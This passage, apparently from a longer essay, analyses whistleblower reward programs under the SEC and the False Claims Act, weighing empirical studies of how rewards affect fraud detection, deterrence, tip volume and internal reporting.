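| If the government does nothing | No case and no award | The relator may go on alone |
| Who can stop the case | The SEC | The Justice Department, with a judge's approval |
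| Share | 10–30% of sanctions collected | 15–25% if the government joins, 25–30% if not |
| Identity | Can stay secret | Public once the court unseals the complaint |
| Wrongdoing covered | Breaches of securities law | False claims on federal money |

A relator's independence matters most when an agency lacks staff or interest, because relators can keep filing suits when the government opens fewer cases. The SEC's whistleblowers had no way to make up the difference when the agency's caseload fell by more than half between fiscal 2023 and 2026. Relators' independence is limited, though, because the government can nearly always end a suit it actively opposes.

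The limit to public money also affects what a relator has to prove. Jackson was concerned about how a company had run a vaccine trial, but to sue under the False Claims Act, she had to argue that false data had led the government to authorize the vaccine and then pay for it. The engineer could sue over faulty parts that her employer sold to the army, and an employee of an AI company could sue over a system that the company lied about to win a federal contract. If their employers sold the same products only to private customers, neither would have a claim under the Act, however much harm the products did.

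## Effects on detecting fraud

Whistleblowers filed a record number of False Claims Act suits in fiscal 2025, and the SEC received about 27,000 tips that year. A rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that the authorities find a larger share of fraud, though supporters of rewards cite such totals as proof that the programs work.

### Why detection is hard to measure

The detection rate is the share of frauds that come to light, but nobody knows how many frauds happen. Suppose companies commit 1,000 frauds in a year and the authorities find 200. If the authorities find 300 the next year, the detection rate may have risen from 20% to 30%, or it may have stayed at 20% while the number of frauds grew to 1,500. A successful program can also reduce the number of frauds found. If rewards raise the detection rate to 30% and companies respond by committing only 600 frauds, the authorities will find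 180, down from 200.

Tips are even harder to interpret, because many contain no useful information. In fiscal 2024, for example, two people sent more than half of the SEC's tips.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, point out that any sample of known frauds leaves out those that nobody catches and those that a company stops so early that they never become public. A study of known frauds can therefore show who exposed them, but not what share of all fraud came to light.

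For years there was little evidence about the programs' effects, probably because most of them were new. Spagnolo and Nyreröd, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, call the later evidence "rather encouraging". The most convincing evidence compares similar places where the expected reward differed.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

People who argue for rewards often say that tips uncover about 40% of fraud. The figure comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which publishes a study every two years of cases that fraud examiners have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2022* gives 42%, based on 2,110 cases, and *Occupational Fraud 2024* gives 43%. The 2026 edition, which covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, also gives 43%, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026).

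Occupational fraud is fraud that people commit against their own employer, such as stealing inventory, forging checks or submitting false bills. The employer usually wants to know about such fraud, whereas in cases under the SEC program and the False Claims Act, the employer is typically the offender. The median loss in the 2026 survey was $104,000, so few of the frauds it covered could have led to the $1 million in sanctions that an SEC award requires.

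The 43% also includes both paid and unpaid tips. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), people most often report through web forms, email and telephone lines. The figure does not come from a comparison of places with and without rewards, so it cannot show what rewards add. An opponent of rewards could equally cite it as evidence that people already report much fraud without a government paying them.

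Not all the tips come from insiders. In the 2024 survey, employees sent 52% of them, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employee tips therefore exposed about 22% of the frauds. Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026) claims about twice that share, saying that "employee tips uncover 43% of fraud cases".

The survey's popular comparison of organizations with and without hotlines has the same weakness. In 2022, those with hotlines had a median loss of $100,000 and took 12 months to detect a fraud, while those without lost $200,000 and took 18 months. Hotlines may well help, but organizations that have them, like those that offer their own rewards, probably have better controls too.

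### Who exposed large corporate frauds

Dyck and colleagues studied frauds committed by companies. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004, and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and some other weak or unsuitable cases, which left 216 alleged frauds. These remained allegations because the companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing.

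For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

In 64 cases the company's management or board revealed the fraud. The table shows who exposed the other 152 and separates health care from all other industries.

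| Who exposed the fraud | Health care | Other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling price) | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Financial analysts | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Media | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Auditors | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| SEC | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Others | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| **Total** | **17** | **135** | **152** |

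Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but they accounted for only 17% of the 152 cases and 12% of all 216. The SEC exposed 10 of the frauds. The researchers could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and investors, so the count for employees may be too low.

The comparison most relevant to rewards is between health care and other industries. Because the government pays for so much health care, an employee who discovers fraud there can often seek a reward through a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries. If there were no real difference between the industries, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 200 samples.

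Dyck and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, and health care companies might have fewer layers of management, so more people see what executives do. Controlling for both raised the estimated gap from 27 to 37 percentage points.

The health care result rests on seven cases. If journalists had exposed three of them first, the employees' share would have been 24%. The decisions to report probably weren't all independent, because the study lists the same man, Donald McLendon, as the whistleblower at both Columbia/HCA, a hospital company, and Olsten, a home care provider. The study's often quoted average reward of $46.7 million comes from three awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, and it lists McLendon for both $35 million awards.

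The study measures employees' share of the frauds that came to light. That share would rise if rewards led employees to expose frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but also if rewards only led them to expose sooner what a regulator or reporter would have found anyway. The correlation fits the theory well, but it doesn't prove that rewards increased detection.

Dyck and colleagues also looked for signs that rewards attract baseless claims. Of the 30 health care suits against large companies, 13 (43%) failed the study's tests of merit, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries. (The paper gives 36.7% for health care, which does not match its own counts.) But these were shareholders' suits, which lawyers tend to file whenever a share price drops sharply, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many baseless reports employees make.

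The paper found no sign that legal protection alone brought more employees forward. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 5 of 38 afterwards, although five cases are too few to show much. The paper proposed extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, and Congress created the SEC program the following year.

### What a whistleblower adds to a case

An insider might help regulators prove a fraud even when they discover it themselves. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched government records of employees' allegations to cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over false financial statements. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their employees paid higher penalties, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and regulators started proceedings sooner.

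The effect sizes that commentators quote come from a 2014 draft. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, it covered 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which had at least one whistleblower complaint. Compliance Week's *Whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought* reports that penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long in whistleblower cases. The whistleblowers were associated with more than $16 billion in additional penalties in total, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' articles.

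The draft also found that enforcement took about ten months longer when a whistleblower was involved. Cases can take longer even if regulators start sooner, because an insider may give them more to investigate.

If the whistleblower caused the 30% increase, awards could pay for themselves even in cases the government already knew about. The engineer's $30 million case would then have brought in about $23 million without her, so her $6 million award would be less than the roughly $7 million she added.

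Call and colleagues found that cases involving whistleblowers drew heavier penalties, but the size of the fraud may explain part of this association. A large fraud usually involves more people than a small one, so it is more likely to produce a whistleblower, and it would draw a heavier penalty even without one. The researchers controlled for factors such as the type of violation and the number of executives involved, but they could not control for everything that makes one fraud worse or easier to prove than another.

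The study also cannot show the effect of rewards, because nearly all of its cases predate the SEC program. Every company in the sample had already faced enforcement, so the study measures what whistleblowers contribute after a fraud is detected, not how many frauds they expose.

### Court rulings that raised the reward

The strongest evidence that rewards cause reporting comes from differences between American courts. The country's 94 federal trial courts belong to 12 regions, called circuits, and each circuit's appeals court sets rules that bind only the trial courts below it. When one appeals court makes qui tam suits more profitable, the other circuits can serve as a comparison. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used three such rulings to study 5,138 qui tam suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012:

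- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in suits it had declined to join. Companies could then pay relators more in return for a broad release from liability. The researchers counted this advantage as ending in 2001, when the same court allowed challenges to triple damages as excessive.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, let relators recover more than the damage they had alleged in their first complaint.
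- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, allowed penalties far larger than the damage.

The researchers compared the change in the affected courts with the change in the others over the same years.

| Outcome | Average per court and year | Change after a favorable ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits | 2.9 | 6.9% more |
| Length of the government's investigation | 409 days | 36.5% longer |
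| Share of suits the government joined | 18% | About 3 points higher |
| Share of suits that settled | 18% | About 3 points higher |
| Share in which the relator first complained internally | 16% | No clear change |

The increase in suits is modest, about one extra suit every four or five years for an average court. It is also uncertain, because in the main analysis it meets only the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance. A second method, which takes each ruling separately and compares the courts it affected with those that none of the three rulings affected, gives a larger and more reliable estimate of about 11%.

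Dey and colleagues found no drop in suits in other courts, so the extra suits don't appear to have moved from other circuits, although relators can sometimes choose where to sue. The rulings had a much smaller effect on suits that the Justice Department started itself, which suggests that the change came mainly from whistleblowers and not from a more active department.

Dey and colleagues argue that the longer investigations and extra settlements show that the additional suits had merit, because the government would quickly drop worthless ones. But the averages cover all 1,786 combinations of court and year, including the quarter or more in which nobody filed a suit, and those appear to count as zero days of investigation and zero percent settled. If so, a court that went from no suits to one ordinary suit would show a longer average investigation and probably a higher settlement rate, even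 if the quality of suits had not changed. This may weaken the finding that higher rewards bring better suits, but it does not affect the finding that they bring more.

In an earlier version, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) were more pessimistic about the quality of suits. They noted that only 30% settled, which they said raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless claims. By 2021 they had compared courts and concluded that larger rewards did not mainly produce weak suits. The settlement rate had barely changed, and it is hard to interpret by itself, because a suit can fail for lack of proof or because the relator cannot afford to continue.

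The result is also hard to generalize for two other reasons. Every court in the study already offered relators a share of the money, so the study shows the effect of making an existing reward more generous, not of introducing one. The rulings also raised the income of relators' lawyers, who follow such decisions and advise clients where to sue, so part of the increase may have come from lawyers accepting cases they would previously have turned away. This may not matter to a government that wants more reports, but the effect could be smaller in a program where insiders file tips without a lawyer.

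### What happened to the relators

Dey and colleagues also tracked what later happened to the whistleblowers, which gives a better estimate of L, the loss in the engineer's inequality, than interviews with a few dozen people. According to the whistleblowers' lawsuits, companies fired 37% of the employees who first complained internally, harassed 16% and threatened 10%. Only about one in five reported no retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found worse treatment in their much smaller group, where 82% of the named employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

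The researchers then used a professional networking site to find the career histories of 89 whistleblowers from listed companies. The whistleblowers took about a year on average to find another job.

- About 52% moved to a job that was as good or better, 10% to a worse one, and 21% became self-employed. The rest could not be classified.
- More than a third changed industry, and 16% moved to another state.
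- In their most recent job, on average eight years after the lawsuit, 58% were doing as well as before or better.

Senior managers seem to have done worse, since none of them found an equal or better job straight away, but there were only six.

The researchers estimated lost income by matching 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company. After the lawsuit, the whistleblowers lived in neighborhoods where the typical income was 7% to 9% lower ($5,500 to $6,500 a year). They were also more likely to face court judgments over debts, especially in the first year. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, divorce or break the law.

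These figures are less alarming than the drug-company relators' own accounts, but they probably understate the damage. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile on a networking site, and someone who loses a salary but stays in the same house shows no loss by this measure.

Dey and colleagues compare these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying an 18.5% chance of settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a relator's share of 20%. However, the $3.8 million average seems to already include years in which a court had no settlements, so the calculation would reduce the reward twice for the risk of no settlement. The 5,138 suits brought in $18.3 billion, an average of about $3.6 million per suit, including those that brought in nothing. A 20% share of that average is about $710,000, before legal fees and any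 split between relators.

Even the larger figure is a poor guide to a typical relator's outcome, because more than 70% of the suits never settled and a few very large settlements raise the average. A loss of $6,500 a year adds up to $130,000 over 20 years, and most relators bear some such loss and receive nothing.

### Whether larger awards bring more SEC tips

The SEC program is harder to study in this way. Most qui tam complaints eventually become public, but tips to an agency stay confidential, so researchers usually see only a selection of them. The SEC's award range has also been the same nationwide since 2011, so researchers can't compare neighboring regions with different rewards.

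In theory, larger rewards may not always bring more tips. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by the accounting researchers Zheng and Nan, in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. With a moderate reward, the manager tells the worker, who may repair the defect or report it. If the reward is too large, the manager has more to fear from telling anyone and may keep the defect from the worker, so it is neither reported nor repaired.

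This effect should be weakest where many employees see the wrongdoing in their work, as in hospital billing, and strongest where a manager can keep a test result private. The False Claims Act evidence comes mostly from health care, which accounted for 56% of the suits that Dey and colleagues studied. An agency that paid for reports of hidden defects might therefore get fewer additional tips than the court rulings suggest.

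## Effects on preventing fraud

A reward program can prevent fraud without paying anyone, because some managers will not commit fraud if they expect an insider to report it. This deterrence does not appear in records of tips, cases or awards, so researchers have to measure it by estimating how much fraud there would have been without the program.

A fall in fraud after a new law may have other causes. Suppose a law offers rewards for reporting false accounts, and the share of companies with suspicious accounts then falls from 12% to 8%. The economy may have improved at the same time, so that fewer companies had losses to hide. Researchers therefore look for a second group that the law affected less or not at all, and subtract its change from the first group's. Dey and colleagues used this method, called difference-in-differences, to compare court circuits. The figures below are invented to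 illustrate the method.

| Share with suspicious accounts | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies newly exposed to the law | 12% | 8% | −4 points |
| Comparison companies | 9% | 8% | −1 point |
| Difference | | | −3 points |

The comparison companies improved by one percentage point without the law, so the exposed companies would probably have gone from 12% to 11% anyway. The law accounts for the further drop from 11% to 8%, a reduction of about 27%.

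The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the law they would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe. If the exposed companies had just had an unusually bad year, they would probably have improved faster than the others anyway, and the estimate would wrongly include that extra improvement as an effect of the law. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, and whether the method finds an effect where the law should have had none.

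### Medicare spending after whistleblower suits

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, used Medicare payment records from 1999 to 2016 to measure deterrence in dollars. He studied four groups of successful qui tam suits, the largest he could trace in the records, and examined how spending changed on the type of care that the whistleblowers had called fraudulent.

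The suspect spending had often been rising unusually fast, so he needed a comparison that had risen in the same way. For each group of suits, he built one from a weighted mixture of other Medicare spending. The mixture could include rises from earlier or later years, shifted to line up with the suspected fraud. He estimated the savings as the gap between actual spending and the mixture over the next five years. Where providers switched patients to another type of treatment, he included the change in spending on that treatment.

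| What the relators alleged | Settlements | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated extra payments for very expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients for a spine procedure that did not require a stay | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
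| **Total** | **$1.9 billion** | **$18.9 billion** |

In total, the suits appear to have saved Medicare about ten times what the defendants paid, but 92% of the savings come from the case in the first row. The other three cases together saved about $1.5 billion against settlements of about $1 billion, which is a much smaller return but still a good one.

The first row is also the hardest to attribute to whistleblowers. Medicare paid hospitals extra for patients whose costs passed a threshold, and hospitals could lower their own thresholds by manipulating their past cost figures. A relator sued the hospital chain Tenet over this in November 2002, when these extra payments were about $500 million a month. They later fell by more than half. But Leder-Luis describes the vulnerable formula as the one in force before 2004, so the rules seem to have changed early in the five years he measured. Hospitals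 would have collected less under a better formula even if they had no fear of whistleblowers. The suits may deserve some credit for exposing the loophole, but a fall in payments caused by closing it is not evidence of deterrence.

Leder-Luis counts savings from the day the first whistleblower filed, which raises a similar doubt. New complaints are sealed, so most hospitals could not have been reacting to the suit itself in the first months.

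He tested the result by applying the same method to each comparison category, as if whistleblowers had sued over that one. None showed savings as large as the hospital payments did. But he names only five comparison categories for this case, and if he used no others, the real case would rank first by chance about one time in six.

He also replaced the comparison mixture with simpler assumptions. If spending would have stayed flat without the suits, they saved $5.6 billion. If it would have kept rising in a straight line, they saved $13.7 billion. A version that removed changes common to all spending in a given month gave an estimate of $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements. However, none of these methods separates the effect of the fear of being sued from the effect of the change in the formula.

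In the Botox case, by contrast, spending rose slightly more than in the comparison, probably because the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraine about two months after the settlement. The suits had objected to its promotion for headaches, and the approval made much of that conduct lawful, so the settlement may have punished past conduct without preventing any in the future.

The suits look like good value for money even without the largest estimate. Leder-Luis puts federal spending on health care qui tam suits at no more than $108.5 million in 2018, and the estimated savings from the three smaller cases would cover about 13 years of spending at that rate. He found no evidence that patients suffered when hospitals stopped admitting them for the spine procedure. He also cites two narrower studies with similar results. In one, investigations reduced the number of artery-opening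 operations at the hospitals involved, and in the other, enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices.

He chose the largest successful suits, though, and only 36% of the health care suits in his data recovered any money. He also did not estimate what would happen without the False Claims Act. His figures may be too low in one respect, since they leave out any providers who gave up other kinds of fraud because they saw someone else sued.

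Leder-Luis's results also bear on how to set rewards. A relator's share depends on the damage already done, but much of the public benefit comes from preventing future fraud. Stopping a small fraud that would have continued for decades may therefore be worth a lot, even though the reward is too small for anyone to sue. Leder-Luis suggests that governments could also pay relators a share of the later savings.

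### Accounting fraud after the Dodd-Frank Act

The SEC program has no obvious comparison group, because it covered every listed American company from the start. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used differences in companies' exposure to state law to create one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false claims acts that covered financial fraud. If one of their pension funds owned shares in a company that lied to investors, the company had arguably defrauded the state, and a whistleblower could claim a reward. Companies partly owned by one of these funds between 2008 and 2010 had already faced the threat of paid whistleblowers. The rest faced it for the first time in 2011, so the SEC program should have affected them more.

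Berger and Lee could not observe hidden fraud, so they used the F-score, which estimates the risk of misstated accounts from a company's published figures. A company that reports sales long before customers pay usually has a higher score. A similar earlier study, *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* (Lee, 2017), reports that a normal score is about 1, while companies known to have misstated their accounts averaged 1.9 in the years they did so.

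According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, the estimated likelihood of fraud fell by 12% to 22% more at the newly exposed companies than at the others after 2011, depending on the statistical model. The sample covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. Lee's earlier comparison of 223 newly exposed companies with 882 others found a fall of about 7%. Both studies found a decrease, but its size depends on the sample and the model.

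A placebo test supports the result. Some state laws covered only fraud against Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, so they should not have made anyone more careful about accounting. When Lee divided companies by their exposure to those laws instead, the effect disappeared.

The main weakness of the finding is that pension funds don't choose shares at random. Companies that no such fund owned were probably smaller and less established on average, and the years before the program included the financial crisis. If those companies recovered from it differently, their sales, borrowing and unpaid bills would also have changed differently, and the F-score is calculated partly from these figures. Lee found no slowdown in growth at companies newly exposed to the state laws, which makes it less likely that a business slump explains their falling scores, but that test does not cover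 the SEC program.

It is also unclear how many managers knew about the threat. They would have needed to know which pension funds held their shares and that state law could treat a lie to investors as a fraud on the state. Lee expected a stronger effect where the funds owned more of the company, because managers would be more likely to notice, but found no clear difference. However, Berger and Lee report that the state laws reduced the likelihood of fraud by 11.5%, and that the effect was greater where whistleblowers could receive more money. The second finding is the most direct evidence in these studies that the reward itself deters fraud.

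Berger and Lee found no effect on audit fees, whereas Lee had earlier found that auditors charged newly exposed companies 4% to 5% less. The lower fees had suggested that managers tightened their financial controls, which made audits easier. Managers may still have done so, but audit fees are no longer evidence of it.

A fall in the score is also hard to turn into a number of frauds. Lee found that the score fell by about 7% at companies newly exposed to the state laws, and she applied that fall to the 0.37% average rate of misstatement in the research behind the F-score. Exposure to those laws would then prevent 0.026 percentage points of misstatement, or two to three cases per 10,000 companies a year. For the SEC program, Berger and Lee applied 17%, the middle of their range, to an estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud, and concluded that 1.9% of them avoid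 it because of the program. That is more than 70 times Lee's figure, mostly because the two calculations assume different amounts of undetected fraud, which neither study measured.

### Aggressive accounting

Wiedman and Zhu's *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (2023) used a different measure and different comparison groups, and also found a significant fall in the likelihood of fraudulent reporting after the program began. The most detailed public account of their results is their summary of an earlier draft, *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

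One study's measures included abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and expenses that a company records before the cash moves, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. They are abnormal when they are larger or smaller than the company's cash flows, sales and property would predict. In data from 2006 to 2014, abnormal accruals fell by about 11% after the SEC program began, and fell significantly more at American companies than at Canadian ones.

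Wiedman and Zhu also found no significant fall in accruals at health care companies, which the False Claims Act already exposed to paid whistleblowers. They took this as a sign that the SEC program caused the fall elsewhere. But Lee's placebo test assumes the opposite, that a law against health care fraud should not affect how companies report their earnings. Both can be right only if health care companies' false bills to the government also distort their accounts, so that the same insiders could expose the billing and the accounting. Otherwise, accruals in health care must have held steady for some other reason, and the comparison is weak evidence about rewards. The Canadian comparison avoids this problem, though Canadian companies did not go through the same crisis or the same wave of new financial rules.

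Their evidence about how companies responded is more useful. Among 224 companies whose internal reporting programs had been rated, those with the weakest programs reduced aggressive reporting most. The published study attributes the reductions to better internal whistleblower programs and more capable members of audit committees, which oversee the accounts for the board. This fits the argument that a government reward gives managers a reason to take internal complaints seriously. Some of the difference may arise only because companies with weak programs had more room to improve.

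Investors seem to have expected the program to do more good than harm. In a study by Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, which CLS Blue Sky Blog summarizes, American share prices rose relative to Canadian and global ones around the main events that led to the program between 2009 and 2011. Share prices reflect expected costs as well as benefits, but other news also moved them in those years, and investors' expectations in 2011 are not evidence of what the program later achieved.

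### Accused companies and unpaid taxes

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (Wilde, 2017) used whistleblower cases obtained from the US government to compare companies accused by their own employees with similar companies. After the complaint, the accused companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde attributes this to managers realizing, after a complaint, that regulators may look at them more closely.

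Employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving at its worst, and such a company will often improve even without a complaint. Comparing it with similar companies removes this problem only if they were at an equally bad point. The study also tests the effect of complaints, not rewards. Rewards would have the same effect only if they produced more complaints of similar quality. The results also don't show whether companies that nobody had accused became more careful.

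Tax collections are a more direct measure than an accounting score, because a government knows how much money it receives. Amir, Lazar and Levi found that collections in Israel rose after the tax authority encouraged people to report evasion. Collections also rise when the economy grows or inspectors work harder, so the finding depends on separating the effect of the appeal for tips from the effects of both.

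### Why rare violations are harder to study

These studies were possible because fraud is common and leaves regular records. Lee's test of the SEC program used 1,105 companies and 7,016 annual observations. Medicare records every claim, so Leder-Luis could follow spending month by month. The harm was in dollars, so researchers could compare savings with costs. They could develop the F-score only because regulators had already caught enough companies to show what false accounts look like.

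Researchers can measure deterrence even when the harm isn't financial, but doing so is harder when the harm is rare. Johnson and colleagues could estimate how job protection affected workplace deaths because fatal accidents were frequent and only some states had adopted the protection.

Suppose that only ten companies could commit some catastrophic violation, and that each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. Suppose also that a reward program halves that risk, a far larger effect than Berger and Lee found for accounting fraud. The chance of ten years without a violation is then about 13% without the program and 37% with it. Ten years without a violation would therefore be only modest evidence that the program worked, and a single violation would not prove that it had failed. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 company-years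 of data with the program and as many without it, and ten companies would take 230 years to produce either set.

Researchers would also have no good comparison group. A new law would probably cover all the companies in a country at once, and companies abroad would work under different rules and might change their behavior in response to their competitors. Researchers could not build a warning score either, without a record of past violations.

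The savings that Leder-Luis measured came largely from stopping conduct that would otherwise have continued. After a single catastrophic act, there may be nothing left to stop, so a program aimed at such acts has to prevent them, either by deterring managers or by prompting someone to report the preparations.

Researchers could still study the smaller steps that precede a severe violation, such as skipped tests, altered records or ignored internal warnings, because these happen more often. They could also check whether companies improve their internal reporting after a reward law passes, as Wiedman and Zhu did. But a company might stop altering records and still make the decision that matters most, particularly if only a few loyal people know about it.

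## Costs and failures of reward programs

Rewards help detect or deter fraud only if an agency separates good tips from bad ones. The SEC's best-known failure to do so did not involve rewards. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC repeatedly from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible, but Madoff's Ponzi scheme ran until he confessed in December 2008. Critics worry that rewards attract so many worthless tips that agencies will be even more likely to miss the next good one.

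### Too many tips

The SEC received an average of 49 tips per workday in 2021, according to law professor Alexander Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). In fiscal 2025 it received 27,000 tips, or about 108 per workday, though two people sent nearly half of them. The same two sent about 7,000 tips in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024. Everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of those years, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, so the two account for all of the apparent growth from 2023 to 2024.

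The number of people who read the tips is harder to find. In *Going Dark(er)*, Platt complains that the SEC has never published the size of the office that screens them, or how often that office refers a tip for investigation. He obtained part of the staffing figures through a freedom of information request, and in his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) he refers to "a few dozen" staff at the SEC and the CFTC together. The SEC's report for fiscal 2022 also left out six statistics it had published for years, including the number of open investigations connected to tips.

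The SEC's system takes in more than 45,000 leads a year, including complaints and referrals from people who aren't seeking awards, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight*. If 30 people screened them, each person would handle roughly six a day and spend about 80 minutes on each lead. That is enough time to reject a vague complaint but not to trace a complicated fraud through a company's accounts. Screeners would probably favor tips that arrive well organized, which usually means a lawyer prepared them.

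The SEC's main sanction for wasting its time is a permanent ban for repeated frivolous award claims, which does little to prevent useless tips. People file award claims after a case has succeeded, so someone who sends thousands of useless tips but never claims an award doesn't trigger the ban. Tipsters sign Form TCR under penalty of perjury, which deters lies, but most bad tips are probably sincere.

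Artificial intelligence lowers the cost of submitting tips that are unlikely to win an award. SEC awards in fiscal 2025 averaged about $1.25 million per person. At that average, a tip that takes $1,000 worth of somebody's time breaks even with a one-in-1,250 chance of an award, while a tip that software writes for $1 breaks even with a chance of one in 1.25 million. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders predicted in *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* (The American Prospect, 2024) that AI would help the SEC's staff process tips but could also multiply the number they receive.

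In November 2026, lawyers for whistleblowers told Jarvis that the surge in AI-written tips had begun, and that it might eventually produce "compelling" cases. The SEC doesn't publish a count of AI-written tips, and the total number of tips it received fell from about 27,000 in 2025 to 26,000 in 2026. That fall doesn't rule out a surge, because tips from everyone except the two prolific senders rose by about three-quarters if those two stopped in 2026, though they fell slightly if the two sent as many as before.

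Outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud have filed nearly half of all qui tam suits under the False Claims Act (FCA) since 2024, according to Justice Department figures in Bantz (2026), *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*. If that share held in fiscal 2024 and 2025, everyone else filed roughly 600 suits a year, compared with just over 700 from all filers combined in 2023. The record totals since then therefore probably don't reflect any increase in suits by insiders.

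The lawyers Bantz interviewed said that complaints that would once have been a paragraph long now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, and that prosecutors are "being deluged". One said that some of his clients had received subpoenas because of AI analysis that lacked context, although in one of those cases the government had misread the data. Most of these lawyers defend companies, and the wave of suits brings them work, so their accounts are more reliable on the number of complaints than on their quality. Bantz's *Whistleblower 'Gold Rush' Might Strain DOJ, Experts Warn* (2026) reports similar fears about the Justice Department's new payments for tips about criminal fraud.

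The government pays nothing for a worthless tip and loses only the time it takes to reject it, and software can help with the screening. The Justice Department has begun asking data miners to explain their methods before it works with them. An agency can also favor tips containing internal documents or the names of witnesses, which outsiders would struggle to produce with software. But screening still takes staff time, and legislatures that create rewards often don't pay for more staff. Schneier and Sanders point out that SEC staffing slightly declined while the program and the markets grew.

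### Going around the company

Companies argued from the start that employees would take problems to the SEC for money instead of telling a manager who could fix them. Iwasaki's research tests this claim most directly. In the model in his *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (2018), a moderate reward can increase internal reporting.

Iwasaki's *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (2025) goes further and calls the claim that rewards considerably discourage internal reporting "unjustified". He asked American adults to imagine working for a carmaker that was selling cars with illegal emissions, and to say how likely they would be to tell the company, how likely to tell the authorities, and how large a reward would have to be to encourage or discourage them. Iwasaki later told Whistleblower Network News that the supposed trade-off had been influential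 "despite lacking empirical support". However, people may not do what they say they would in a survey, and in his model a large enough reward does end internal reporting.

Records of real cases mostly support him. The SEC used to report that roughly 75% to 85% of the insiders who won awards had first raised their concerns internally or knew that the company was aware of the problem. It dropped this statistic and others in fiscal 2022, so nobody outside the agency can check whether the share has changed. The figure also leaves out whistleblowers who didn't win awards, a problem Dey and colleagues avoided by studying all qui tam suits. They found no clear change in internal complaints after court rulings had made rewards larger.

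The SEC tries to protect companies' internal reporting channels by treating an internal report as a reason to raise the award percentage. But for awards under $5 million, it already presumes the full 30%, whether or not the whistleblower told the employer. Most awards probably fall under that limit, since the 2025 average was $1.25 million. Someone who expects a small award therefore gains no money by going to a manager first, and may face retaliation sooner.

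### Waiting for the fraud to grow

The engineer's reward would grow from $6 million to $9 million if she waited a year. To cancel that gain, the SEC would have to penalize the delay by cutting her share from 20% to about 13%. The law allows that cut, since the minimum is 10% for anyone who qualifies for an award. If a fraud more than tripled in size, waiting would increase a whistleblower's reward even after the largest possible cut, from 30% to 10%, provided no one else reported first.

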